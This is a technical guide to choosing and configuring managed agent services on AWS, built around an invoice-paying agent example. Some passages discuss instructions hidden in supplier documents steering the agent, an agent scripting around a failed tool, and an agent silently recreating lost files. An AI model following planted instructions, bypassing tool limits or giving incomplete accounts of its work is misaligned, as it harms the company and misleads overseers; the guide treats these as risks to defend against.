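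A single question with a single answer doesn't need stored state. For a short response that needs no lasting workspace, OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends calling the Responses API directly or using a basic agent without a sandbox.

Bulk classification doesn't need stored state either, even when the job is large. Suppose the company wants to sort 50,000 old invoices into expense categories. The application can make a separate call for each invoice and save the category under the invoice number. After a crash, it runs only the invoices that have no category yet. Putting all the invoices in one stored conversation could make the results worse, because earlier invoices could influence the category of later ones, and a malicious instruction hidden in one supplier's document could affect all the rest. The team should also turn off the default 30-day storage, since nobody will continue these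 conversations and the copies are more data to protect.

If the task can't simply start again, the reason usually points to what the team needs:

- If the agent waits for a person, the team needs to save the history and a reliable record of the task's status. The first or second level may be enough.
- If a restart would waste hours of work, the agent needs regular checkpoints, and a managed session starts to look attractive.
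- If the agent builds up files or leaves programs running, it needs an environment that survives the pause, or a way to rebuild one.
- If the agent pays, orders, sends or deletes anything, each such action needs protection against duplicates. This is true at every level, even for an agent that makes only two calls.

The invoice agent fails the test on two counts: it waits two days and it pays someone. It needs stored state and a request key, but it doesn't clearly need a managed runtime. Its 90,000 tokens fit easily into the context window (the most text a model can take into account at once), which OpenAI puts at 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. If the agent works only through database lookups and a payment function, it doesn't need its own computer either. A competent team could build it with a saved history and one well-designed database table. The case for the managed service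 gets stronger if the agent also works on spreadsheets for hours, or if the company wants dozens of such agents and has nobody to maintain the loop.

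## Choosing who runs the agent and where

An AWS customer has at least five ways to get an agent that survives a two-day pause, including Bedrock Managed Agents. They differ in who operates the harness and where the model and the agent's commands run. The customer is responsible for preventing double payments in all five.

### Five ways to run an agent

The company can write the loop itself and send every call to the Responses API on Bedrock. Its program is then the harness, the model runs on AWS, and the lookups and the payment function run wherever the company likes. The company also has some choice of models, because AWS publishes sample code in OpenAI's request formats for models from Mistral, DeepSeek, Meta and others.

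AgentCore handles more of the work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs*, customers can use AgentCore's services separately and combine them with open-source frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI and with any model, including those outside Bedrock such as Google's Gemini.

AgentCore customers can bring their own agent loop, but since April 2026 AWS has also offered one. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds new features to help developers build agents faster* (2026), a developer specifies a model, instructions and tools, and AWS's harness runs the agent. Each session gets its own small virtual computer with files and a command line. AWS made the harness generally available in June, so a company that only wants someone else to run the loop can already buy that from AWS and choose which model to use.

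Bedrock Managed Agents also runs on AgentCore by default, so its main addition is the Codex harness, which OpenAI develops together with its models.

With the Agents API, OpenAI runs the same harness on its own service. Commands can run in OpenAI's sandbox, on the customer's machines, or with one of nine partner companies, including Cloudflare and Vercel. An AWS customer could keep the agent's computer inside its AWS network, but the harness and the model would still run on OpenAI's service, so any contract prices the agent read from a spreadsheet would be sent to OpenAI.

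Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock is the newest option, in preview since 1 December 2026. AWS operates it using Anthropic's harness, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026). The agents' code runs in the customer's own AWS account, and the preview covers 14 AWS regions, according to *Anthropic推出Claude Managed Agents预览版* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists built-in tools for running commands, editing files and searching the web. The overview covers every platform where Anthropic offers the product, so buyers should check that the tools they need work on Bedrock.

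| Option | Who operates the harness | Where the model runs | Where tools and code run | Models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop over the Responses API on Bedrock | Customer | AWS | Wherever the customer chooses | OpenAI's and some others on Bedrock | Generally available |
| AgentCore | Customer, or AWS with the AgentCore harness | AWS or elsewhere | AgentCore, plus any outside tools | Any | Generally available |
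| Bedrock Managed Agents | AWS | AWS | AgentCore by default | OpenAI's | Public preview |
| OpenAI's Agents API | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, a partner or the customer | OpenAI's | Public beta |
| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Customer's AWS account | Anthropic's | Preview |

The name Claude Platform on AWS can mislead buyers. Customers reach the service through their AWS accounts, but Anthropic operates it on infrastructure it manages itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS supplies only the login, access control and billing.

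The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, the older product that many tutorials still describe. AWS renamed it Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it as before, but AWS directs everyone else to AgentCore.

### What the Responses API on Bedrock lacks

AWS runs its own version of the Responses API, so a feature that OpenAI adds to the original doesn't automatically appear on Bedrock. OpenAI keeps a comparison of the two in its guide to Bedrock. On 29 November 2026 it listed these features as available from OpenAI, at least on some models, but missing on Bedrock:

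- Remote MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. With this feature, the API itself contacts the tool, and the customer's application doesn't have to.
- The shell tool, for running commands on a computer.
- Multi-agent work, in which one agent hands parts of a task to others. OpenAI itself still offers this as a beta.
- Mid-turn steering, which lets a user redirect the model while it is still working.
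- WebSocket connections, which stay open between calls.
- Asynchronous tool calling, so that the model can go on working while a slow tool runs.
- Programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that makes several tool calls and passes on only the useful results.
- Hosted file search, image generation, a "pro" mode and updates to the reasoning settings.

These missing features matter less to a team that writes its own loop, because the loop can do much of the work. Bedrock supports ordinary function calls, so the invoice application can connect to an MCP server itself and offer the server's tools to the model as functions. It can also manage without mid-turn steering. If a supplier's credit note arrives during call 15, the application can include it in call 16. Multi-agent work takes more effort, since the application has to start the extra agents, give each its own history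 and combine the results.

The missing WebSocket connections are harder to replace. The 40% speed-up that Yu and Nathan reported for agent loops came partly from keeping a connection open, and a loop on Bedrock can't use that method. The lost speed might matter for a support agent with a customer waiting on the line, but hardly for an agent that waits two days for a manager.

Bedrock also has two addresses for these calls, Runtime and Mantle, which offer different features. Hosted web search works only on Mantle, as does background mode, which lets a long request run without the caller waiting for it. Yet AWS has recommended Runtime for new applications since August. A team that follows this advice and later wants hosted web search will have to send those requests to Mantle, where OpenAI's guide lists GPT-6 Astra only in AWS's Oregon region.

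Switching to another company's models wouldn't avoid the problem. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists similar features missing from the ordinary Claude API on Mantle, including the MCP connector, hosted code execution and skills. Anyone who wants these features on AWS has a reason to consider a managed agent service, where the harness can supply them.

Bedrock Managed Agents fills some of the gaps, but it isn't clear how many. AWS confirms on its product page that the service has memory and skills and can "coordinate tools and specialized agents", which covers multi-agent work. The page doesn't mention remote MCP servers, the shell tool or mid-turn steering.

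OpenAI's documentation for the Agents API covers MCP, running commands and steering. Bedrock Managed Agents uses the same harness, so it may well support them too. Running commands seems especially likely, because the harness comes from a coding agent and AgentCore gives it a computer. Steering is less certain because in the Responses API it needs a WebSocket connection, which Bedrock doesn't offer, though a managed service could implement it differently. A team that depends on any of the three should test it in the preview before choosing the service.

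### The case for a harness built for one model family

Bedrock Managed Agents runs only OpenAI's models, although AgentCore's harness accepts any model. The usual justification for this restriction is that a harness works better when the same company develops it alongside the model.

Part of the argument is about maintenance. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) points out that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and that these go out of date as models improve. Suppose the invoice company's first model often added up columns wrongly, so the company's developers made the loop check every sum three times. A later model might get the sums right, but the company would still pay for the extra calls until somebody noticed. OpenAI similarly says that developers often have to rework a harness to benefit from a new model, and offers to do this for them.

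This is a good argument for using a maintained harness, but a weaker one for using a harness that works with a single model family, because AWS can maintain the AgentCore harness too. A combined product could still have an advantage because OpenAI can adjust both the model and the harness, while AWS can't easily train the model to suit its harness. For example, the model may have had much more practice with the exact file-editing tool it will use.

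There is little public evidence for the size of that advantage. In OpenAI's launch post for the Agents API, Jack Weissenberger, the chief technology officer of Ciridae, reported that the company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and that delays fell to a quarter of what they had been. But Ciridae was comparing the API with its own earlier setup, in which subagents had been "cumbersome" to coordinate, so better subagent support could explain much of the gain. OpenAI's harness beat Ciridae's homemade one, but a well-built harness for any model might have done so too.

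For a more useful comparison, an AWS customer can run the same OpenAI model on the same 200 old invoices, once with the AgentCore harness and once with Bedrock Managed Agents. If the results are about equal, the customer can keep its choice of models without losing quality. Similar results seem quite possible for the invoice agent, which mostly looks up records and compares numbers. A difference is more likely when an agent works for hours, fills up its context window and divides the job among subagents, because the harness then has more to do.

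When the provider handles maintenance, the agent can also change without the company doing anything. OpenAI promises "versioned access" to new capabilities in the Agents API, which should help. A company whose agent proposes payments should ask AWS whether it can keep Bedrock Managed Agents at a tested version, and for how long.

### What ties a team to OpenAI and AWS

A company that uses Bedrock Managed Agents depends on both AWS and OpenAI, and its dependence on OpenAI's models is the more restrictive of the two. If a Claude or Gemini model turned out to read scanned invoices better, the company couldn't use it without leaving the service.

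The systems around the model tie a company to AWS. AWS stores the sessions, and each agent's permissions are AWS permissions, which don't work on other clouds. Because of Amazon's exclusive arrangement, the nearest equivalent elsewhere is OpenAI's own Agents API. Both use the same harness, so an agent should behave similarly after a move, but the company would still have to check how much of its code works there and set up data access again.

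Some commentators think agents are now much easier to move than this. *The Runtime Is the Moat*, a spring 2026 newsletter article by pumpingcode, points out that OpenAI has separated the harness from the computer on which the agent runs commands, so a developer can switch sandbox providers without rewriting the agent. It concludes that the cloud, the model and the harness have become "three independent decisions".

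The point about sandboxes is right, but the conclusion goes too far. As the article explains, OpenAI designed the harness together with its models, so choosing that harness largely determines the model. Choosing Bedrock Managed Agents also determines the cloud. The title's word "moat", a barrier that protects a business from competitors, describes this arrangement better than "independent" does.

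A careful team can still keep much of its agent portable, and the most valuable portable part is probably the connections to tools. If the company puts its purchase-order lookup behind an MCP server, the Agents API, Claude Managed Agents and AgentCore can all use it. The company needn't rewrite the lookup to do this, because AgentCore can turn existing company software into MCP tools. Written instructions can move too, though the company should retest them with any new model.

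The Codex harness is open source, which reduces lock-in because a team could in principle run it on its own machines. The team would then have to provide everything else a managed service includes, such as reliable storage, recovery after crashes and isolated computers for the agents. A small team might find that too much work.

AgentCore's harness is easier to leave. A developer can export an agent from it as code for Strands, an open-source framework, according to sabin, a personal blog that follows AWS releases. A company could start with the managed loop and later run the loop itself.

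Anthropic goes further for customers who accept its models. *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announces a version that customers run entirely on their own machines, with their own session database. They can send model calls to Anthropic, Bedrock, Google or Microsoft, and developers use the same core APIs as in the hosted service. This version is only in private beta. If it works as described, a team tied to Claude could still choose among several places to run the model.

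Unfinished work is difficult to move in any of these cases. An invoice waiting for approval has a history in one provider's format, perhaps with encrypted reasoning that another company's model can't use. The practical course is to finish such invoices on the old service and start new ones on the new service. The overlap would be short if approval takes two days, but an agent that runs for months is a bigger problem.

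Suppliers can also withdraw a product. AWS gave only 30 days' notice before it closed Bedrock Agents to new customers, so a company that had spent the spring planning to adopt it had to sign up quickly or choose something else.

A company that writes its own loop reduces these risks but then relies on the two or three employees who understand the code, and they too can leave with about a month's notice.

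### When each option makes sense

A company's rules may determine the choice regardless of features. A company that bans preview software from any process involving money can use only AgentCore or the Responses API on Bedrock for those processes. If its contract prices must stay within AWS, it can't use the Agents API.

Writing the loop over the Responses API is reasonable when an agent needs only a few tools and someone will maintain the code. The basic invoice agent fits this description and has little need for the missing features. This approach becomes less suitable as the number of agents grows, because the team has to maintain storage, recovery and monitoring for all of them.

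AgentCore suits a team that wants AWS to run more of the system but doesn't want to commit to one company's models. It also suits an agent that already works in LangGraph or another framework. US government contractors might also consider it because it is generally available in GovCloud, AWS's separate region for government and regulated work. AgentCore's harness is the only managed loop among the options here that AWS customers can use today without accepting a preview or beta.

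The Agents API makes sense for a team that is allowed to send its data to OpenAI and needs the Codex harness with documentation already available for MCP, steering and command execution. It currently stores data only in the United States and doesn't support zero data retention, which will rule it out for some companies. An AWS customer could still use it with invented invoices to learn how the harness behaves.

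Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock is the better candidate if Claude does best on the company's documents and the agent's code has to stay in the company's AWS account. A team that may later want to run the whole service itself has another reason to try Claude Managed Agents. The preview is only days old, so the first project should be one that can fail without much damage.

Bedrock Managed Agents makes sense for a company that has settled on OpenAI's models, has to keep the work inside AWS, and has tasks long enough for the Codex harness to make a difference. The invoice company could reasonably use the preview to check a year of supplier statements in spreadsheets, with subagents working on different suppliers and a person reviewing the corrections. In the meantime, the 40-call payment agent can run on the company's own loop or on AgentCore, and should move only if the Codex harness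 handles the same invoices clearly better.

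## Setting up an agent and running a long task

OpenAI's guide to its models on Bedrock refers readers to Bedrock Managed Agents for running agent sessions on AWS. AWS's product page for Bedrock Managed Agents covers features and customer quotes, but gives no set-up steps, model list, supported regions or session limits. Searches in early December 2026 found no fuller AWS guide, though customers may find instructions once they log in.

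The best public substitute is the documentation for OpenAI's Agents API, which uses the same Codex harness. AWS may have renamed settings, changed limits or left features out, so a team can only infer from that documentation how the AWS product works.

| | Documented by AWS | Inferred from OpenAI's Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's, with no list | OpenAI's examples use GPT-6 Astra |
| Regions | "Globally available AWS infrastructure", with no list | Nothing useful, since OpenAI runs that service itself |
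| Tools | The agent can coordinate tools and connect to AWS services | Functions, MCP servers and built-in tools such as web search |
| Skills | Included | Folders in the agent's computing environment |
| Computing environment | AgentCore by default | None, one from the provider, or the customer's own |
| Subagents | "Specialized agents" | Each has its own context, and the customer sets how many can run at once |
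| Longest session | No figure | No figure |

OpenAI's sample code logs in with an OpenAI key and connects to OpenAI's servers, so a developer who copies it unchanged will start the agent there, and the company's invoices will leave AWS.

A team probably needs an AWS account, an administrator's permission to use the preview, and a region that offers both the service and the chosen model. For ordinary calls through Bedrock's Mantle address, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Northern Virginia and GPT-6 Astra in Oregon. Managed Agents may be available in other regions, so the team should check its account before it sets up databases or tools in one region. If the region is unsuitable, that should be obvious early, because the model will be missing from the available choices or the first request will fail.

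The team also has to decide how its application logs in. For long-running applications that call Bedrock, OpenAI recommends AWS's standard credential system over a fixed key. Its libraries can then fetch fresh credentials and sign each request. The same advice makes sense for an application that has to contact an agent again after two days, because a temporary key that works on Monday may have expired by the time the manager replies on Wednesday.

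### The parts and the traffic between them

AWS confirms that the Codex harness, the OpenAI model and AgentCore work together inside AWS. The traffic shown between them in this diagram is inferred from OpenAI's description of the Agents API.

```
            The company's application
             |                    ^
   messages, |                    | events,
   function  |                    | function
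   results   v                    | calls
  +--------------------------------------------+
  |   Codex harness, with the saved session    |
  +--------------------------------------------+
       ^                ^                ^
       | prompts,       | commands,      | requests,
       | outputs        | results        | results
       v                v                v
  OpenAI model     AgentCore        MCP servers
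  on Bedrock       sandbox          (outside tools)
```

When the company's application sends an invoice, the harness adds it to the session, assembles a prompt and calls the model. If the model responds with a call to one of the company's own functions, the harness passes the call to the application and waits for a result. For other tool calls, the harness sends commands, such as one that opens a spreadsheet, to the sandbox and contacts MCP servers directly. In each case, it saves the result in the session and calls the model again.

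Most of this traffic bypasses the application. The application can follow the work through events, which are short reports that a command has finished or that the agent needs something. If the application crashes, the agent can still run commands and use MCP servers, but it gets stuck when it needs one of the company's functions.

The word "session" has several meanings in AWS's services. In Managed Agents, a session is one lasting run of an agent. AgentCore runs each of its own sessions in a separate microVM, a small virtual machine isolated from the others, according to Le Fil IA's *Prévisualisez vos applications web en direct* (2026), an article on a French AI news site. A Managed Agents session might therefore use more than one AgentCore session if its computer stops and another replaces it. AWS's documentation also describes *CreateSession*, an operation in its separate checkpoint storage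 for conversations, which creates a place to save text but doesn't start an agent.

### Choosing the agent's settings

In the Agents API, a developer can supply all the settings in the request that creates a session. It still helps to choose them in order, because they depend on one another.

The developer first chooses a model and writes its instructions. The invoice agent's instructions might list the documents to compare, the largest difference to ignore and when to ask for approval. The developer can also supply an output schema, which fixes the form of the answer, so that the accounting program receives the invoice number, amount and status in separate fields rather than in a paragraph. Tests on old invoices should reveal whether the model is too weak for the job, because a weak model will miss discrepancies or ask managers about invoices that are fine.

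The Agents API lets a developer save these settings and reuse them across sessions, but changes to a saved agent apply only to new sessions. If the company finds a mistake in its instructions while 200 invoices are waiting for approval, those 200 sessions would continue with the old instructions. Developers can change the model, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) and the service tier in an existing session, but OpenAI doesn't list instructions among the settings they can change. The company would have to send a correction to each session or start those invoices again.

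The company can then connect the agent's tools as functions or through MCP. A function suits the payment, because the company's own code receives every payment request and can check it before contacting the bank. MCP suits the purchase-order lookup, which several agents might share. AWS supports MCP in AgentCore, but that doesn't tell us how a managed agent connects to an MCP server inside a company's private network. The team should test that connection early with a harmless lookup.

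The two kinds of connection fail differently. OpenAI warns that if the code for a function isn't running, the agent can remain waiting for a result. The invoice then goes unprocessed, with no error message. If an MCP server is down, the agent may finish its work without the delivery note. The team can catch this by asking for a list of the documents the agent compared and rejecting any payment proposal that lacks one.

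Connecting many tools also lengthens the prompt, because the model needs a definition of each tool's name, purpose and inputs to call it correctly. For example, 100 definitions of 300 tokens each would add 30,000 tokens to every prompt, three times as much as the invoice agent's starting documents. The Agents API therefore offers tool search, which loads only the definitions that seem relevant. OpenAI says this also preserves the model's cache, the stored calculations that make repeated prompts cheaper.

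Tool search depends on the quality of the tool descriptions. If the company names its delivery-note lookup "WMS query 4", the harness may not load it when the model needs a delivery note. The agent might then report that it has no access to delivery notes, even though the tool is connected and working. An agent with only six tools can skip tool search and load all six definitions at the start.

The Agents API also offers programmatic tool calling. With it, the model could write one program that looks up all 300 lines of a supplier's statement and returns only the four that don't match, which keeps the other 296 results out of the prompt. Bedrock's ordinary Responses API supports a form of tool search but not programmatic tool calling. Managed Agents may have both, since the harness could provide them, but a team should try them on AWS before designing a large job around them.

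Skills come after tools because they often explain how to use those tools. A skill is a folder with a written procedure and any files that go with it. For instance, a skill might explain how to handle a credit note and include the accounts department's form. The harness applies a skill when it is relevant, so the general instructions can stay short.

In the Agents API, the agent loads these folders from its computing environment, so a developer who gives an agent no environment should put essential procedures in the instructions. OpenAI's examples keep the folders in `/workspace/capabilities/skills`. If a skill is in the wrong folder, the agent may still produce a sensible answer by improvising a procedure. To check that the agent loaded the skill, a developer can test it with an invoice that only the company's own procedure would handle correctly, such as one from a supplier whose credit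 notes the company always applies to the following month.

Without a computing environment, the Agents API offers no command line, file-editing tool or workspace files. If the team later adds spreadsheets to the invoice agent's work, the agent may say it can't open them, or try to do the comparison from whatever text it already has.

AgentCore is the default environment for Bedrock Managed Agents, so AWS presumably allows others, but its product page doesn't name them. In the Agents API, customers can connect their own laptop, a Docker container (a packaged program with everything it needs to run) or a function on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running code on demand. A small program called an executor carries out the commands there. The customer has to start the machine, reconnect it if the connection drops, preserve its files and shut it down. OpenAI advises checking that no command is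 pending before shutdown. A mistake here may stop a command halfway or leave the session waiting for an environment that no longer exists.

An AgentCore feature that AWS introduced in October gives each session a protected web address, where a person can open a page the agent is building and see it change as the agent saves its files, Le Fil IA reported. A manager could use such a page to review a supplier comparison before approving it. The team would first have to check whether AWS offers these addresses for managed agents.

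The last choice is whether to use subagents, and the invoice agent probably shouldn't have any. A subagent is a helper that the main agent gives part of a task. It has its own context, so it can read hundreds of pages without filling up the main agent's. Subagents work well for jobs that divide into independent parts, such as checking a year of statements from 12 suppliers. In the 40-call invoice task, most lookups depend on the one before, so a second agent would have little to do.

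Customers of the Agents API set how many subagents can run at the same time. OpenAI's launch post uses three and its overview uses four, but these are example settings, not stated maximums. I found no limit for AWS. With four subagents running at a time, the 12 suppliers would take about three rounds if each took the same amount of time. AWS expects this style of work to spread. Matt Wood told Haranas that AWS sees more small, specialised agents in place of large ones that try to do everything.

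Because a subagent has its own context, it may also lack information the main agent has. For example, if the main agent has read that a supplier changed its name in June but doesn't pass this on, the subagent checking that supplier may report six months of missing invoices. When the main agent combines contradictory reports or two subagents do the same lookup, the task has usually been divided poorly, and adding more subagents will probably make the problem worse.

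### Running the invoice task

The invoice run follows the sequence of the Agents API, so every step is inferred for AWS. The exact requests may look different there.

The application first creates a separate session for each invoice, with the chosen settings and supporting documents, so that one supplier's documents can't influence another's invoice. It receives a session ID, which it should save with the invoice in the company's database. Otherwise, it would have to search a list of sessions to find the right one when the manager replies.

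The Agents API accepts up to 4 MiB in one request. The 10,000 tokens of starting text take up only about 1% of that, but a scanned contract can be much larger. Encoding a file as text also makes it about a third bigger, so a 3.5 MiB scan would exceed the limit. The application can upload big documents to the agent's environment, where separate limits apply. If only invoices with long attachments fail at the first step, request size is the first thing to check.

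The agent then starts a turn, which is one cycle of work within the session. The application can follow the turn through streaming or webhooks. Streaming keeps a connection open and delivers each event as it happens, which is useful for a person watching a screen. A webhook is a notification that the service sends to the company's own web address when the session's state changes. Webhooks suit the invoice agent better because streaming would require keeping a connection open for two days. AWS may use another notification system for the same purpose.

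Streams also don't replay events that the application missed. If the connection drops just before the agent asks for approval, the application may show "checking invoice" for days while the agent waits for a manager who never got the request. To recover, the application has to retrieve the session and read its current state. It's sensible to do this regularly, even when nothing seems wrong.

After call 20, the agent needs the manager's approval. The developer can handle this with an ordinary function, perhaps called `request_approval`, that takes the supplier, invoice number and amount. When the model calls it, the session's status changes to `requires_action` and the agent waits. The application emails the manager and leaves the call unanswered until the manager decides.

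The developer could instead have the agent end its turn with a payment proposal. The session then becomes idle until the manager's decision arrives as a new message, which starts another turn in the same conversation.

Using a function is neater because it ties the decision to a specific request and amount. But the request has to stay open for two days, and OpenAI's guides to sessions don't give a time limit for this. Ending the turn depends only on the saved session. The team should test the function method by leaving an approval request unanswered for longer than its slowest manager usually takes, including a long holiday weekend. If the function call expires, the agent can end its turn instead. With either method, the payment function should check the company's own approval record before it pays, because a statement in the conversation doesn't authorize a payment.

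When the manager approves the payment on the third day, the application retrieves the session and finds the waiting call in OpenAI's `required_actions` list. It returns the decision with the turn and call identifiers so that the harness can match the decision to the call. If a supplier has sent a credit note in the meantime, the application should include it in the same result. The harness adds the result to the 50,000 tokens it has kept, and the agent continues with call 21.

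A message sent to an idle session starts a new turn, but a message sent while the agent is working steers the current one. Suppose a clerk writes "check last month's invoice too" during call 25. The agent may treat this as a change to its current task and look into the older invoice before it finishes the payment. If the clerk meant it as a separate job, the application should open a separate session for it. When a turn unexpectedly grows from 40 calls to 80, a message like this may be the cause.

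If someone notices a serious mistake, the application can cancel the turn. This stops the agent but keeps the session and its earlier work available. Cancelling does not recall a payment that has already reached the bank.

After call 40, the application has to check whether the work succeeded. It should look for an event that reports the turn as completed, failed or cancelled, because a session can become idle after a failure too. OpenAI points out that even a completed turn can contain failed tool calls. For example, the agent might have paid the supplier, failed to update the ledger and then written a final message as usual. If the application treats every completed turn as a paid invoice, such errors will surface only at the end of the month, when the ledger doesn't match the bank statement.

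The application can retrieve the saved messages and tool calls, which OpenAI calls items, to see what happened. It should then compare the result with the bank's record and the ledger. Once the company has copied anything its auditors will need, it can delete the session. OpenAI removes a deleted session from the API immediately but may take longer to erase the underlying data.

The Agents API can start an agent at a set time or on a regular schedule when no invoice or person triggers the work. The agent can run in a new session or in an existing conversation. For a monthly check of supplier statements, a new session is easier to inspect because it contains only that month's documents. An existing conversation would carry over what the agent learned earlier, but it would get longer every month.

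### What compaction can lose

A 90,000-token invoice fits in GPT-6 Astra's context window of 1,050,000 tokens. But if the company put successive invoices of that size into one session, the twelfth would bring the total to 1,080,000 tokens, which exceeds the window.

The Agents API handles this with compaction. As the session approaches the limit, the harness replaces earlier material with a shorter version and continues. Developers who write their own loop over OpenAI's Responses API can set the threshold for compaction. An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets it at 200,000 tokens, which the invoice agent would reach during its third invoice. Developers can also request compaction separately. A low threshold keeps prompts shorter, but the model works from summaries sooner and more often.

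OpenAI says compaction preserves the information that the agent needs to continue, but the harness has to write the summary before anyone knows what the rest of the task will require. After 11 invoices, for example, the summary may record that a supplier owes the company a credit but omit which invoice it belongs to. If the agent needs that detail for the fourteenth invoice, the detail is no longer in the prompt. If the session runs long enough for another compaction, the harness may summarise the earlier summary.

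A summary is more likely to lose exact details than the general course of the work. For example, it may keep "the manager approved the payment" but drop "up to £4,200, if the missing pallet arrives". This would be hard to spot in the agent's next message, which might be confident and consistent with the summary. Warning signs include repeated lookups, round numbers where the documents have exact ones, and questions that somebody has already answered.

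A company can guard against lost details by keeping amounts, invoice numbers and approvals in a database and having the agent look them up again just before it acts. Permanent rules should go in the agent's instructions, not in a message halfway through the work. It's also worth forcing at least one compaction during testing. The tester can mention an unusual condition early, add enough unrelated documents to fill the context window, and then give the agent a task that depends on the condition. A short demonstration won't reveal lost details because nothing in it gets summarised.

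### Memory from one session to the next

A session's history contains the messages and tool results from one run of the agent. Memory across sessions would let the agent use what it learned while checking January's invoice when it checks February's, such as an employee's explanation of how a supplier bills freight.

AWS says the managed runtime handles memory, but doesn't explain on its product page whether this includes memory across sessions, what the agent saves, or how a customer can correct what is saved. OpenAI describes how an Agents API session keeps its own state and resumes, but doesn't list shared memory between sessions among the harness's features. AgentCore lets developers set up separate memory stores, and Managed Agents may use these. Until AWS clarifies this in its documentation, a team should assume each new session starts with only its settings, skills and whatever its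 tools can find.

The team can test the agent's memory in a few minutes by giving it a made-up fact about a supplier in one session and asking about it in another. The test works only if the fact is absent from the agent's instructions, files and databases, since the agent could otherwise look it up there. In ordinary use, an agent without memory between sessions will ask the same question about freight every month.

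False memory is worse than no memory, because an agent that remembers a freight rule as applying to the wrong supplier may stop reporting real overcharges, and no error will appear. For facts that affect payments, the company would do better to add a notes field to its supplier database that records who entered each note and when. The agent can read this field when it starts each invoice, and a person can correct a wrong entry once for all new sessions.

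Keeping one session per supplier for years, so that its history serves as memory, could work for a supplier with a few invoices a year. A busy supplier's session will eventually go through repeated compaction, and the company would then be relying on an old summary for the facts it wanted to keep.

### When the sandbox stops, and how long a session can last

In the Agents API, a session can survive without its sandbox because the harness maintains the session, including the conversation, and the sandbox only runs commands and holds files. If the sandbox shuts down during the two-day wait, the manager's decision can still go into the session. The agent then needs another computer before it can run its next command.

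Who provides that computer depends on the earlier choice of environment. If the provider manages the sandbox, it can also supply a new one. If the customer supplies the computer, the session adds a connection request to the same `required_actions` list that it uses for function calls. The application then has to start a machine, restore the files and connect the executor. An application that handles only function calls will ignore this request, and the manager's approval will appear to have no effect.

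The new computer may not contain everything that was on the old one. A developer can specify packages and starting files in the settings, but AWS's product page doesn't explain how stopping a managed agent's AgentCore computer affects files the agent created. A developer can test this by having the agent create a spreadsheet, leaving the session alone for two days and then asking for a figure from that file. If the agent recreates the spreadsheet without mentioning it, the original was probably lost, and the new version may contain different data.

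AWS's product page and OpenAI's guides to running and managing sessions don't give a maximum session length. OpenAI mentions agents that run for days, and Wood forecasts that they will run for years, but neither gives a limit that customers can plan around.

A session may exist for months even though its sandbox stops after an hour, its login expires overnight and an unanswered function call has its own limit. A team should ask AWS about all four time limits. For the invoice agent, the team's own database should also hold the original documents, the proposed payment, the manager's decision and whether the bank has paid, so that the team can start a new session if the old one disappears. The new agent would have to repeat some lookups, but the company could finish the invoice without asking the manager again.

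## Limiting what the agent may do and where its data is kept

The invoice agent pays suppliers, possibly while nobody is watching. An instruction such as "never pay more than £5,000" works only if the model follows it. The company needs limits that still hold when the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's document. It also needs to know who keeps copies of the contracts and invoices the agent reads.

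### Whose permissions the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as an employee. If it uses a senior clerk's account, it can open everything the clerk can, including payroll. If the clerk may approve small payments, the agent can approve the ones it proposes itself. The log shows the clerk's name either way, so an auditor can't tell which of them took an action. When the clerk leaves and an administrator closes the account, the agent stops working.

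An agent in Bedrock Managed Agents has its own AWS identity, so its actions appear under its own name. An administrator can revoke its access without locking anyone else out. This suits an agent that works for the whole accounts department.

It works less well for an agent that many people share. If all the company's staff can ask one agent about contracts, that agent's identity needs access to every contract that any of them may see. A salesperson could then ask about a contract they aren't allowed to open and get an answer. AWS's remedy for agents on AgentCore is to pass the user's authorization along with the request, according to thenote.app's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*. The database or document store then checks what that user may see, so access doesn't depend on the model.

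AgentCore's identity service lets an agent get access in its own right or act for a user who has logged in and agreed to it, according to a machine-written account on Zenn of an AWS talk.

When an agent acts for a user, the system has to establish who that user is. AgentCore offers two methods. One checks a signed token from the company's login system, including who issued it and whether it has expired. The other accepts whatever user name the calling program supplies, which AWS considers suitable for development. For production, AWS recommends permitting only the signed token, but its ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore permits both methods. A team that kept this policy from its prototype might let a faulty program identify its user as the finance director.

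### How IAM decides on a request

AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) controls what each user or program may do in an AWS account. A role is an identity that a program can take on temporarily. According to AWS, users and roles have no permissions by default, so an administrator has to write policies that specify the permitted actions, the resources they apply to and any conditions.

When the agent tries to open an invoice, IAM checks whether a policy allows the agent's role to read that file. IAM denies the request if no policy allows it, or if a policy explicitly forbids it, even if another policy allows it.

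The policies apply however the agent makes the request. This matters for an agent with a command line, because it may write a script to fetch a file after an ordinary tool has failed. The policies also block the script if it uses the agent's role, but it might succeed if someone has left an administrator's password in the sandbox.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

In words, the agent's permissions could look like this:

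- The agent may read incoming invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes and contract prices.
- It may add a record to the table of proposed payments.
- It may read the table of approvals but not write to it.
- It may call the payment function and no other function.
- It may not read the bank password, change anyone's permissions, edit the payment function or delete logs.

IAM denies any action that nobody has allowed, but the explicit prohibitions in the last line will still hold if someone later gives the agent's role a broader policy by mistake.

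The payment function has a separate role, which can read the approvals and the bank password. When the agent calls it with an invoice number and an amount, the function looks for a manager's approval of that invoice and compares the amounts. It refuses the payment if they differ or if the amount requested is above £5,000. The function should also take the supplier's bank account from the approval record, so that the agent can't redirect the money after the manager approves the payment. The manager gives approval in an application that requires their own login.

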